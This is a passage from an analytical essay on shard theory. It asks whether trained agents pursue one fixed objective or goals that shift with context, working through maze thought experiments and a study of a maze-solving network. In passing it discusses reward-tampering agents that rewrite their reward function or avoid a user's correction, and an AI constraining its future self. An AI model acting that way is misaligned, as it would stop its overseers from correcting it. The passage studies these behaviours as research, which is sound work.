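Pope acknowledged that most of the theory's successes are explanations of facts that people already knew, but maintained that it still rules things out. For example, people do not usually feel anxious near tall sunflowers, and the theory gives no reason why they should, because no innate reward circuit responds to sunflowers. In obedience experiments, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, who resembled those they had learned to defer to. The theory could not easily explain similar deference to someone holding a chihuahua.

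The interview also showed how easily the theory can be adjusted to fit a counterexample. Pope suggested that fairly simple, sensory influences determine most food choices, and that people's philosophical principles become active mainly when they reflect. Filan, a vegan, objected that his principles do determine what he orders from a menu. Pope replied that Filan was unusual, and that people may learn a preference for consistency that leads them to extend their moral principles to animals. That may be true, but anyone can add a preference to explain a choice after the fact. The explanation would be more convincing if someone could predict from a person's history of rewards whether that person would become vegan.

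Some human evidence fits the theory less well. Twin studies suggest that political attitudes are partly heritable, though the theory says that values come from experience. Shard theorists can answer that genes influence how people learn without specifying what they will value, as they probably do for mathematical ability. *Shard Theory* also acknowledges the difficulty that adults get better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. If a crude innate circuit assigns credit, growing wiser should not change how it does so. The overview says that confusions like this might falsify the theory, and that the research programme will probably not succeed.

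### Finding a shard

The more basic objection is that no agreed definition of a shard is precise enough to find one in a network. Pope and Turner's definition traces each shard to similar past reinforcement events, but it doesn't specify how similar the events must be, or where one computation ends and the next begins. Researchers can therefore apply the term whether they find two goals or a single goal, which they can call a large shard that many situations activate. Until the definition is stricter, the term adds little to a description of what the agent did.

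*Shard Theory* makes the problem worse by counting very simple circuits as shards, including those that only recognise an input and produce a rote sequence of behaviour. An automatic door does the same. If such circuits count as goals, almost every trained network has several goals, and the contextual-goals model is true but uninteresting.

The bidding account provides a partial answer, because a shard that does no planning can still affect an agent that plans. An agent whose juice shard makes its planner look for juice can find new ways to get it, while an agent with only a reaching reflex will stop when the bottle moves out of reach. The experiment with the rat and the relocated water can distinguish these two cases. By this stricter standard, a shard counts as a goal only if it changes what the agent makes plans to achieve. Reflexes that bypass the planner then fit neither the single-objective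 model nor the contextual-goals model, since both describe how an agent ranks its plans.

*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* later proposed finding shards by looking at how training changes a network. Each reinforcement update shifts the network's weights in some direction. The proposal is to collect many updates and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a second network that learns a set of common directions and approximates each update as a combination of a few of them. Each learned direction would count as a shard, and the updates that use it would be the similar reinforcement events in the original definition. A single update could contribute to several shards.

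The proposal describes an experiment that nobody had yet run and lists the practical obstacles. Because a large network has so many weights, storing enough updates would take a lot of memory, and the autoencoder might be too large to train. Updates might also be too complicated to approximate with around a hundred directions at a time. However, a 2025 study found that reinforcement changes language models very sparsely, so a small set of directions may be enough.

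Even if the method worked, it would not distinguish goals from skills. An agent with one objective also goes through many kinds of update. Some might improve its steering and others its jumping, and the autoencoder would label all of them as shards. An experimenter would still have to strengthen or remove one direction at a time and see whether the agent pursued a different goal or only got better or worse at pursuing the same one.

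## Where the two models predict different things

A behavioural experiment can distinguish between the two models only where they predict different choices, and such cases are harder to find than they seem.

### The two models in symbols

On the single-objective model, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected score on a fixed function U:

choose the plan that maximises E[U(plan)]

E stands for expectation, an average over the results the agent thinks the plan could have, weighted by likelihood. A new situation can change which plans are possible and what the agent expects from them, but not U.

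On the contextual-goals model, each goal i has its own function Uᵢ, and the present context c determines how much weight each goal has:

choose the plan that maximises Σ wᵢ(c) · E[Uᵢ(plan)], summed over the goals i

This has the same form as the illustrative rule for how a baby's shards might bid for plans. Both reduce to a single objective if the weights never change. In pure switching, one goal has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the agent plans for one goal at a time.

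Researchers who study animals already fit contextual-goals models to behaviour. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, combine several reward functions using a small network that weights each one at every step, based on what the animal has done so far. They fitted the model to the paths of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth, where a port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. On paths held back for testing, the model's log-likelihood was −0.871 with one reward function and −0.646 with three, where a value closer to zero means that the model gave more probability to the moves the mice made. The three reward functions roughly matched fetching water, returning to the entrance and exploring.

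This evidence for several goals is weaker than it looks, because the single reward function in the comparison could depend only on the mouse's location and next move, not on its thirst or how long ago it last drank. Even a mouse that wanted only water would have a reason to leave the port for 90 seconds, and a reward function that ignored the delay would predict its path badly.

The method tracked the switches of a simulated agent that Sheng and colleagues built with two goals, so it can find several goals where they exist. But it also found four "intentions" in recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. These look more like stages of one task than four goals. The better fit shows that an agent's history affects what it does next, which is consistent with both models.

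### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Anyone can rewrite the contextual-goals formula as a single function of the context and the plan. With Uᵢ(plan) as the expected score:

U(c, plan) = Σ wᵢ(c) · Uᵢ(plan)

An agent that maximises the right-hand side also maximises the left. We can therefore say that an agent that seeks cheese in blue light and a corner in red light has one objective, "cheese if blue, corner if red". Similarly, any behaviour can be described as maximising a single objective. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines, for an arbitrary policy, a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose, and zero otherwise. The policy is optimal for that function by construction.

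Treating the context as an input to a single function can be useful. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) learn a mapping from contexts to rewards by observing experts, so that an agent can act well in new contexts. They tried this on records of physicians treating patients with sepsis. For their purpose, it doesn't matter whether a physician has one goal for all patients or a different goal for each type of patient. A researcher who wants to know which is true has to rule out some of the functions U could be.

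Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and it has faced this problem from the start. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. As Mario Martin notes in lecture slides on their method, these always include a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good.

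Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a class of agents whose choices are partly random, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by seeing the agent act under two different discount factors (the rate at which it devalues later rewards) or in sufficiently different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a related proof that observing sufficiently different environments can let an observer apply an inferred reward to new ones without identifying it completely. But Cao and colleagues assume that the agent has the same reward function throughout, which is what the two models disagree about.

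Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents that may also plan badly. An observer then has to infer both the reward function and the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

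Observing this agent in more environments does not necessarily reveal what it optimises, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as one in which the agent gets a reward for doing whatever it does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so a mouse that walks to the cheese might like cheese and plan well, or hate cheese and plan as badly as possible.

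Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goals requires assumptions that no amount of behaviour can supply. To compare the two models, it is reasonable to assume that the agent plans fairly well by its own standards and that a single objective ranks plans only by their results. Under these assumptions, a cue that affects neither a plan's results nor the agent's beliefs about them cannot change how an agent with one objective ranks its plans. If such a cue did change the ranking, the single-objective model would then be false. Researchers can also look inside an artificial agent for evidence that behaviour alone does not provide, since two networks with the same policy may compute it differently.

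### One objective, two destinations

Suppose that an agent in a maze values cheese at 10 and a certain corner at 6, and that each step on the way multiplies the value by 0.9. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one. The corner is two steps away, and the experimenter puts the cheese at one of two distances:

corner, 2 steps: 6 × 0.9² = 4.86

cheese, 4 steps: 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56

cheese, 12 steps: 10 × 0.9¹² = 2.82

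The agent goes to the cheese when the cheese is four steps away and to the corner when the cheese is 12 steps away. It uses the same values and the same discount both times, although someone who saw only these destinations might think that nearby cheese activates one goal and distant cheese another.

The single-objective model also makes a more exact prediction. This agent prefers the cheese when it is at most four steps farther away than the corner, because 0.9⁴ is above 0.6 and 0.9⁵ is below it. The same rule should hold in mazes of every shape, so an experimenter can find the switching point in a few mazes and use it to predict the agent's choices in others.

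The prediction depends on the discount being a constant factor per step. Any other form of discounting can make an agent's preferences reverse as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that would like to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but prefers to go home once it has bought the membership. Suppose the maze agent instead divides each goal's value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. With the corner 12 steps away and the cheese 16, the corner scores 0.46 and the cheese 0.59, so the agent sets off for the cheese. If the first ten steps lead towards both, the corner then scores 2.00 and the cheese 1.43, so the agent turns to the corner. It would seem to change its goal partway, although no cue had changed and it still valued the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6.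 A fair comparison between contexts therefore has to keep the distances the same.

### Changing only a cue

Suppose again that the discount is constant, and that the maze has had blue light so far. The cheese is four steps away and the corner is two. The experimenter then turns the light red, without changing the distances or what the agent gets at either destination. If the agent has a single objective and doesn't take the light as a sign of anything else, it still goes for the cheese and still accepts up to four extra steps.

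If the agent's goals depend on context, red light may change their weights. Suppose it doubles the corner's weight, so that reaching the corner is now worth 12. From two steps away, the corner scores 9.72 and the cheese scores 6.56, so the agent goes to the corner. In red light, it would choose the cheese only if the cheese were at least two steps nearer than the corner. If red light switched off the cheese goal completely, the agent would ignore even cheese right next to it.

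A smaller effect would be easy to miss. If red light raised the corner's value by only a tenth, to 6.6, the agent would accept three extra steps for cheese instead of four. Its choices would change only in mazes where the cheese was exactly four steps farther away than the corner. If red light doubled both weights, the agent's choices wouldn't change, because they depend only on the ratio between the weights. An experiment that finds no effect is therefore evidence only about the cues and distances it tested.

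A cue can also change an agent's choices without changing its goals. Red light might often have coincided with a locked door in front of the cheese during training. An agent with one objective could have learned that it has only an even chance of reaching the cheese in red light. It would then score the cheese at 3.28, half of 6.56, and go to the corner, which scores 4.86. If its weights are fixed after training, it may keep this belief no matter how many times it sees the door open.

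*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives a small example of how this can mislead an observer. An expert knows which of two contexts it is in, but the observer doesn't. The expert goes left in one context because the left-hand state is more rewarding, and right in the other because of what it can reach from there. An observer who ignores the contexts and infers the rewards from how often the expert visits each state can wrongly conclude that the right-hand state is more rewarding.

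An experimenter can distinguish some beliefs from weights by changing where objects are. If red light makes the agent expect a locked door in a corridor, the agent should avoid that corridor even when it leads to something else the agent values. If red light reduces the weight on cheese, the agent should care less about cheese wherever it is. But this method does not work for beliefs about the cheese itself. An agent that, in red light, believes half of all cheese is worthless makes the same choices as one that gives cheese half the weight, because the probability and the weight multiply the same number. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need separate evidence of what the agent expects to find, perhaps from a probe.

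The rates at which an agent trades one thing for another provide a broader test. If an agent with one objective values a piece of cheese as much as two coins in blue light, it should do the same in red light, whereas the rate can differ between the lights for an agent with contextual goals. But a single objective can still value a tenth piece of cheese less than the first, so the experimenter should compare occasions when the agent already has the same amount. Hunger complicates experiments on animals in a similar way, because it changes what eating does for them.

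### Choosing in one context what happens in another

A defender of the single-objective model could reply that the agent values reaching the corner in red light more than reaching it in blue light. The colour of the light is then part of the result, so U can depend on it. The agent's choices can't refute this reply if the light stays the same from the choice until the agent arrives. To test it, the experimenter has to change the light between the choice and the arrival, and the agent has to know beforehand that the light will change.

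Suppose the light starts blue and always turns red after two steps. The agent chooses between a corridor to the cheese and a corridor to the corner. Each is four steps long, and its door locks once the agent enters. The cheese is worth 10 by either set of weights, while the corner is worth 6 by the blue weights and 12 by the red ones. By the blue weights, the cheese scores 6.56 and the corner 3.94, so the agent should choose the cheese. By the red weights, the cheese still scores 6.56 but the corner scores 7.87, so the agent should choose the corner. Its choice in blue light shows which weights it applies to events that will happen in red light.

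In symbols, let V(s, c) be the value of being in state s by the weights of context c, and let γ be the discount of 0.9. The agent could be maximising either of these sums over future steps t:

by its present weights: Σ γᵗ · V(sₜ, c_now)

by the weights then in force: Σ γᵗ · V(sₜ, cₜ)

An agent that values each future event by the weights that will be in force when it happens has a single objective. The value of an event depends on the state of the world at that time, including the light, but not on the light in which the agent makes its choice. The agent therefore ranks the same future events the same way in blue light and in red. Similarly, a person who likes ice cream more in hot weather can plan in January to spend August near an ice-cream shop. An agent that values future events by its present weights ranks the same events differently when the light changes, and no fixed function of those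 events can reproduce both rankings.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same distinction for agents whose reward function can change while they act. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function mistakenly favours rocks, but the user corrects it to favour diamonds if the agent visits them. The agent can also change the function using special tiles.

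An agent that scores each future moment by the reward function in force at that moment uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collects both. An agent that scores the future by its current reward function, and foresees how a change to that function would affect its later actions, avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores the possibility that it will change has no reason to avoid the user or use the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds.

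The maze agent would face a similar choice if it could control the light. Suppose the light is blue and the cheese and the corner are equally far away. An agent that evaluates outcomes by the weights in force when they occur has a reason to turn the light red, because it can then get 12 for the corner instead of 10 for the cheese. An agent that uses its present blue weights gains nothing by doing so. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives an extreme example, a chess program that can rewrite its own utility function. If the program evaluates the future by whatever function it will have then, it does best by adopting one that assigns maximum utility to everything. If it uses its present function, and predicts that the change would make it worse at winning, it keeps that function.

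### Provision for a later change of goal

An agent with contextual goals might protect its present goal from a later one. To test this, the experimenter builds two routes. An open path reaches a junction after two steps, and the cheese and the corner are each two steps further on. The light turns red at the junction. A separate corridor leads to the cheese in five steps and has a door that locks behind the agent.

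Suppose the agent uses its blue weights and knows that it will prefer the corner once the light is red. It expects the open path to end at the corner, which is worth 3.94 by its present weights, so it takes the locked corridor to the cheese, which is worth 5.90 by that route. An agent that uses its blue weights without foreseeing the change takes the open path, expecting cheese worth 6.56, but turns towards the corner at the junction.

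*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) calls agents that foresee changes in their own preferences "sophisticated" and those that don't "naive". In its example, naive Alice and sophisticated Beth have similar preferences about where to eat but behave differently on the way there. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) suggests that an advanced AI could likewise try to constrain its future self to follow its present plan.

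Taking the locked corridor would be strong evidence against a single objective with state-dependent values, because an agent with such an objective would take the open path to the corner for 7.87. An agent unaware that the light will change would also take the open path, because it would expect to reach the cheese sooner that way. But the planner could still have cheese as its only goal if the agent also has a reflex that pulls it towards the corner in red light. Taking the locked corridor would then protect the goal from the reflex, just as hiding the Oreos could protect a person's fitness from a habit.

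Running the experiment in reverse separates these explanations. The light now starts red and turns blue at the junction, and the locked corridor leads to the corner. A sophisticated agent with two contextual goals takes the corridor, because the corner is worth 7.09 by its red weights and the agent expects the open path to end at the cheese, worth 6.56. A planner that wants only cheese has no reason to take the corridor.

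If the agent never takes a locked corridor, that proves much less, since a naive agent with several goals wouldn't take one either. Sheng and colleagues' model of the mice assumes this naivety, because it plans for each reward function as if that function were permanent. The training method may also affect whether an agent is naive. Everitt and Hutter's paper cites analyses of two common learning algorithms, SARSA, which learns from the next action the agent takes, and Q-learning, which assumes that the next action will be the best one. These analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA may naturally produce agents that allow for their own later changes, while Q-learning may produce agents that ignore them.

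The length of a detour is an unreliable sign of foresight, because what it shows depends on what else the experimenter assumes about the agent. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models an agent that passes a tempting donut and incurs a penalty for controlling itself. An agent assumed to be naive keeps well away from the donut, because it wrongly expects to incur that penalty again later, while one assumed to be sophisticated passes exactly one step away.

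### Agents between the two models

Some plausible designs do not fit neatly into either model. An agent might have one planner that accepts different goals, as in Ruthenis's account of an agent that works out a suitable goal for each new game. Whether such an agent has one objective depends on how it selects those goals. Suppose it always aims for the corner in red light because corners used to lead to points there, and it then learns that they no longer do. If it derives its goals from a constant aim of scoring points, it should choose a different goal without further training. If red light activates the corner goal directly, it should keep going there, at least until training weakens the connection.

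A single objective can also have many terms. An agent might give fixed weights to cheese, corners and short routes, with a separate part of the network computing each term. Researchers who found these parts could easily mistake them for shards. But if the agent has a single objective, how much farther it will travel to get cheese should not depend on the light.

Alternatively, the agent might learn its utility function from examples, using one network to score every future it imagines, including futures unlike any it has met. That network could score cheese at 10 in familiar rooms and at 3 in an unfamiliar one simply because it generalises badly. A planner searching for the highest score will also tend to find futures that the network scores too highly. An agent with one evaluator could therefore behave as if it had several goals.

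Counting evaluators is a risky way to tell the two models apart, because one network that takes the whole situation as input can implement either a fixed ranking of results or the context-dependent function U(c, plan). To find out which it implements, the experimenter has to change the cue while keeping the results the same. If the scores change with the cue, the experimenter should also check whether the changes match what training rewarded in each context, as shard theory predicts, or look like scattered errors.

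In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Joe Carlsmith separates agents by how easily one can distinguish their goals from the rest of their thinking. A clean agent has something like a goal slot, attached to an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. The engine includes the agent's world model and its ability to reason from means to ends. A messy agent pursues goals through a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations activate, so its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can plan a task they have never done before, but they also sometimes take a cookie just because they walked past the jar.

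Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy agents is separate from the question of how many goals an agent has. A clean agent could put cheese in its goal slot whenever the light is blue and the corner whenever it is red, while a messy agent's heuristics could all happen to lead to cheese in every light. Like Ruthenis, Carlsmith expects varied tasks to favour explicit reasoning over local heuristics, but such reasoning can serve one goal or many.

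### Looking at components and editing them

An experimenter can also compare the models by disabling parts of the network. If a single component ranks plans in both lights, disabling it should disrupt the agent's choices in both. If disabling one part stops the agent from seeking cheese in blue light but it still seeks the corner in red light, that would be some evidence for separate goals. The evidence would be stronger if disabling another part had the opposite effect. However, a single objective with separate terms could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter also needs to know whether the weights on those terms change with the light.

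Editing the network can test this more directly. The experimenter could find the activity that differs between red and blue light and copy the red version into the network while the light is blue. If the agent has contextual goals, it should begin to accept only the trades it normally accepts in red light. If it has one objective and no relevant beliefs about the light, its choices should stay the same. Under a single objective, an edit that halves the value of cheese should also move the agent's switching point by the same amount in both lights. Under contextual goals, there may be an edit that moves the switching point in one light only, by changing the weight that this light gives to cheese.

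An edit can send the agent somewhere new without changing its goal. If the experimenter edits the agent's internal record of where the cheese is, an agent with one fixed objective will go to the false location, because its objective is still to reach the cheese and its record of the location is now wrong.

In a messy agent, an edit may also change goals and skills together. Carlsmith imagines two people of equal general ability who apply to work on a factory farm. One cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal-welfare causes, while the other enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably do the job less well, because horror and compassion get in the way. Values and competence are similarly hard to separate in a network whose heuristics serve as both. If an edited agent reaches the cheese less often, it may want the cheese less, or it may have become worse at finding its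 way. Carlsmith also suggests that training may be unable to redirect a messy agent with one small adjustment and may have to change many of its heuristics and patterns of attention. So if an experimenter's small edit fails to redirect an agent, the agent may still have a goal that can't be edited in one convenient place.

The table sets out what each model predicts for these observations, assuming that a single objective ranks plans only by their results.

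| Observation | One fixed objective | Goals that depend on context | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue changes while payoffs and distances stay the same | The agent makes the same choices | Choices shift towards whatever the cue activates, most visibly when two options score almost the same | The agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that the cue predicts different results; the experimenter tries a cue that activates nothing |
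| Exchange rates between two things the agent values | The same in every context | Different in different contexts | Hunger; a tenth piece of cheese being worth less than the first; discounting that is not a constant factor per step |
| A choice in context A about events in context B | The agent gives the same events the same value in either context, though that value may depend on B | The agent uses A's weights, and may restrict its later choices if it foresees the change | The agent doesn't know that the context will change; it has one goal and restricts itself to avoid a reflex |
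| Components that evaluate plans | The same component, or the same set with fixed weights, ranks plans in every context | Different components matter in different contexts, or their weights change | One objective has terms in several places; one evaluator gives different rankings in different contexts |
| Effects of edits | A change in the value of cheese has the same effect on trade-offs in every context | An edit can change the weight on cheese in one context only, and copying the signal for a context brings that context's priorities with it | The edit changes a belief about where the cheese is, or damages a skill |

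## Does a change of behaviour show a change of goal? The maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a real network that faces almost the same choice between cheese and corner as the imaginary agent. The network controls a simulated mouse that runs to the cheese in some mazes, but in others ignores it and heads for the top-right corner. The researchers concluded that the network "pursues multiple context-dependent goals", and believed they were the first to locate the representation of a goal inside a trained policy network. Turner supervised the project, which tested shard theory's predictions.

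The study gives good evidence that the maze affects where the mouse goes, but weaker evidence that the maze changes the mouse's goal, because an agent with a single objective would also go to different places in different mazes.

### How the mouse learned

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for their work on goal misgeneralisation. It has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, which pass small filters over an image to detect local patterns. At each step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture alone. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest path between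 any two squares.

The 15 versions of the network were each trained on 100,000 generated mazes, but differed in where the cheese could appear during training. For version 1 it was always in the top-right corner, for version 2 anywhere in a block of 2×2 squares there, and so on up to 15×15. When Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the corner and then moved it, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, much as the CoinRun agents ran past the coin. Mini and colleagues mainly studied version 5, which also tends to go to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. This is more surprising, because the corner was only a rough guide to the cheese's location in its training.

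One argument for several goals is that the mouse seems to have learned an attraction to both the corner and the cheese. If reaching the corner were its only goal, it would have missed most of the cheese in the 5×5 block during this training, but it got the cheese in nearly every episode. It also doesn't go to the cheese wherever it is, as it should if cheese were its only goal.

But the mouse could want only cheese and have a mistaken belief about where to find it. In training the cheese was always at the top right, so the network may have learned to send the mouse there to look. We would still need to explain why the mouse keeps looking in the corner when the picture shows the cheese somewhere else. Perhaps the network fails to recognise cheese in unfamiliar places. Researchers can check this by looking inside the network.

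### Predicting whether the mouse gets the cheese

To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 new mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere. They discarded mazes where the mouse had no choice, for example because the cheese lay on the way to the corner, and those where the cheese was in the 5×5 block used in training. That left 5,239 runs. Each of these mazes has a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

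The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on three distances. If p is the probability that the mouse gets the cheese, the method finds the numbers a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that best fit the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

where d₁ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, d₂ is the straight-line distance between the same two squares, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. All three b's came out negative, so the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was greater. On mazes held back for testing, the equation predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. It therefore removes a little over a third of the errors that come from always guessing "cheese".

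Mini and colleagues take this predictability as evidence that the mouse's goal depends on the context and is not chosen at random. That contrast is reasonable, but a single objective is also possible, because the choices of the imaginary agent with one objective were predictable from the distances too.

The outcome is also a rough measure of what the mouse was trying to do. In some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and the regression groups these runs with those in which it went to the corner. The network outputs probabilities, so a longer path gives the mouse more chances to go wrong. If it took the correct step 97 per cent of the time, it would complete a four-step path without a mistake in 89 per cent of attempts, but a 20-step path in only 54 per cent. The real difference would be smaller because the mouse can recover from a mistake, but some of the effect of path length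 could come from mistakes alone.

The team dealt with this problem by editing mazes by hand. They lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and looked only at the probability of the first step towards the cheese. This probability reliably fell, so path length influences the choice itself, which is consistent with both models.

### Distances that should not matter

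The two straight-line distances are more informative, because an agent that gave the cheese and the corner fixed values, and knew how many steps away each one was, would not need them. The table shows how much each distance contributed and whether the effect appeared in the other networks. The researchers checked versions 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each, and left out versions 1 and 2 because they never went after cheese outside the top-right area.

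| Distance | Accuracy without it (82.4% with all three) | Networks, out of 13, in which a greater distance made cheese less likely | Expected from fixed values and accurate path lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% | 13 | Yes |
| Straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% | 13 | No |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% | 9 | No |

The distance from the cheese to the corner has by far the largest effect, and this effect appears in every network. Shard theory has a natural explanation for this. In training, the mouse earned its reward by turning towards cheese close to the corner, so cheese there should activate the cheese goal most strongly.

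However, the team also described a fixed objective that could produce this effect. Suppose the mouse is rewarded on every turn for being close to the corner, gets a bonus for eating the cheese, and doesn't know that eating it ends the episode. Fetching the cheese delays its arrival at the corner, and it loses more reward the farther from the corner the detour takes place. In an invented example, the mouse loses one point per turn for every square between it and the corner, and the cheese is worth 60 points. Ignoring any discount, an eight-step detour loses it about 40 points at five squares from the corner and about 120 points at 15 squares. The mouse would fetch the cheese in the first case and leave it in the second, though its objective is the same in both. The team doubted that objectives of this kind would hold up under detailed testing, but thought they deserved a fair test.

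Another result fits a fixed objective better than the researchers allowed. Because the mazes have no loops, the path between the cheese and the corner passes through the decision square. If the number of steps to the cheese stays the same, a longer path between cheese and corner means that the corner is farther away. A mouse that discounts both destinations should then be more inclined to take the cheese. Consistent with this, Mini and colleagues found a positive coefficient (1.142) for the path between cheese and corner in a regression on six distances.

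They treated the result as a statistical artefact, because the distance between the cheese and the corner had a negative coefficient when it was the only distance in the equation. But a fixed objective can explain the change of sign. When the other distances are left out, a long path between cheese and corner often means that the cheese is far from the decision square, which makes the mouse less likely to get it. The six distances overlap so much that the positive coefficient may still be an artefact, and the distance from the decision square to the corner did not help predict the outcome by itself. It isn't safe to conclude from these regressions that the mouse ignores how far away the corner is.

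### Cheese that looks close

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese provides the best test of the three. If two pieces of cheese are equally many steps away, but one is just behind a wall and the other is across the maze, an agent with fixed values and accurate path lengths should treat them alike. Mini and colleagues report that the mouse prefers the one that is closer in a straight line, and they describe its pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated".

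The evidence for this effect is weak. The number of steps and the straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886, so it is hard to separate their contributions. Leaving the straight-line distance out of the equation lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out made no difference. The team tried to edit mazes so that only this distance changed, but such mazes are hard to build, and the results were mixed. In an appendix, they say they are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps, though they suspect that both matter.

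In the other networks, the coefficient for this distance was zero for versions 3, 11 and 12, negative but very close to zero for versions 10 and 13, and positive for version 14, where cheese that looked farther away was slightly more attractive. The zeros do not prove there was no effect, because this kind of regression penalises every coefficient and may drop one of two variables that carry nearly the same information. But if visual closeness generally activated a cheese goal in these networks, the effect should be more consistent.

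Even a solid effect would have another explanation. The network has to estimate path lengths from a picture, and straight-line distance is a cheap clue to them. Suppose that a mouse has the imaginary agent's values and discount, but estimates the path to the cheese as the average of the true number of steps and the straight-line distance. The cheese is 12 steps away and the corner, which the mouse judges correctly, is five:

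corner, 5 steps: 6 × 0.9⁵ = 3.54

cheese 4 squares away in a straight line, estimated at 8 steps: 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30

cheese 10 squares away in a straight line, estimated at 11 steps: 10 × 0.9¹¹ = 3.14

The mouse goes to cheese that looks close and ignores cheese that looks distant. One explanation is that it has a single objective but judges distance poorly. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the mouse misjudges the distance to other destinations in the same way, or by training a probe to read its estimate of the path length.

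The regressions also record only one choice per maze, so they can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves, which the team weakly suspected.

### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues also looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network's activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the picture. They watched these channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 with positive values wherever the cheese was.

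To check that the network uses this information, the researchers ran it on a second maze and substituted the activations of the 11 channels from that run for those from the first maze. If the channels matter only because they record where the cheese is, this should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should act as if it were where it was in the second maze.

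Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry something else.

A second measurement, the change in action probabilities averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, was less impressive. Swapping the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere in the second maze and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. For 11 other random channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The difference is in the predicted direction, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that it is smaller than they would expect if the channels recorded only the position of the cheese. This may be partly because the average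 includes many squares where the position of the cheese does not affect the best move.

The most striking experiment changed a single number. The researchers chose one cheese-tracking channel, number 55, and set one of its 256 values to +5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they took the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ of the correct action at each of the n steps on the direct path to the target, and calculated

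(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is a typical probability per step, so it allows a fair comparison between short and long paths. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average over all targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. With a probability of 0.647 at each step, a mouse would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about once in 78 attempts, although it could still arrive after some wandering.

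Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits worked worst for targets far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse still usually went to the top right.

### A goal or a belief about where the cheese is?

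A reader of the team's early results asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only record where the cheese is. A team member answered that any motivation must consist of simpler operations, none of which looks like a motivation on its own. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the whole part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a place, normally where the cheese is.

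This is a fair way to use the word, but it leaves open which model is right. An agent with one objective would also contain a computation that draws it towards the cheese. To support contextual goals, the researchers would need to show that the strength of this attraction depends on something other than the results of going to the cheese.

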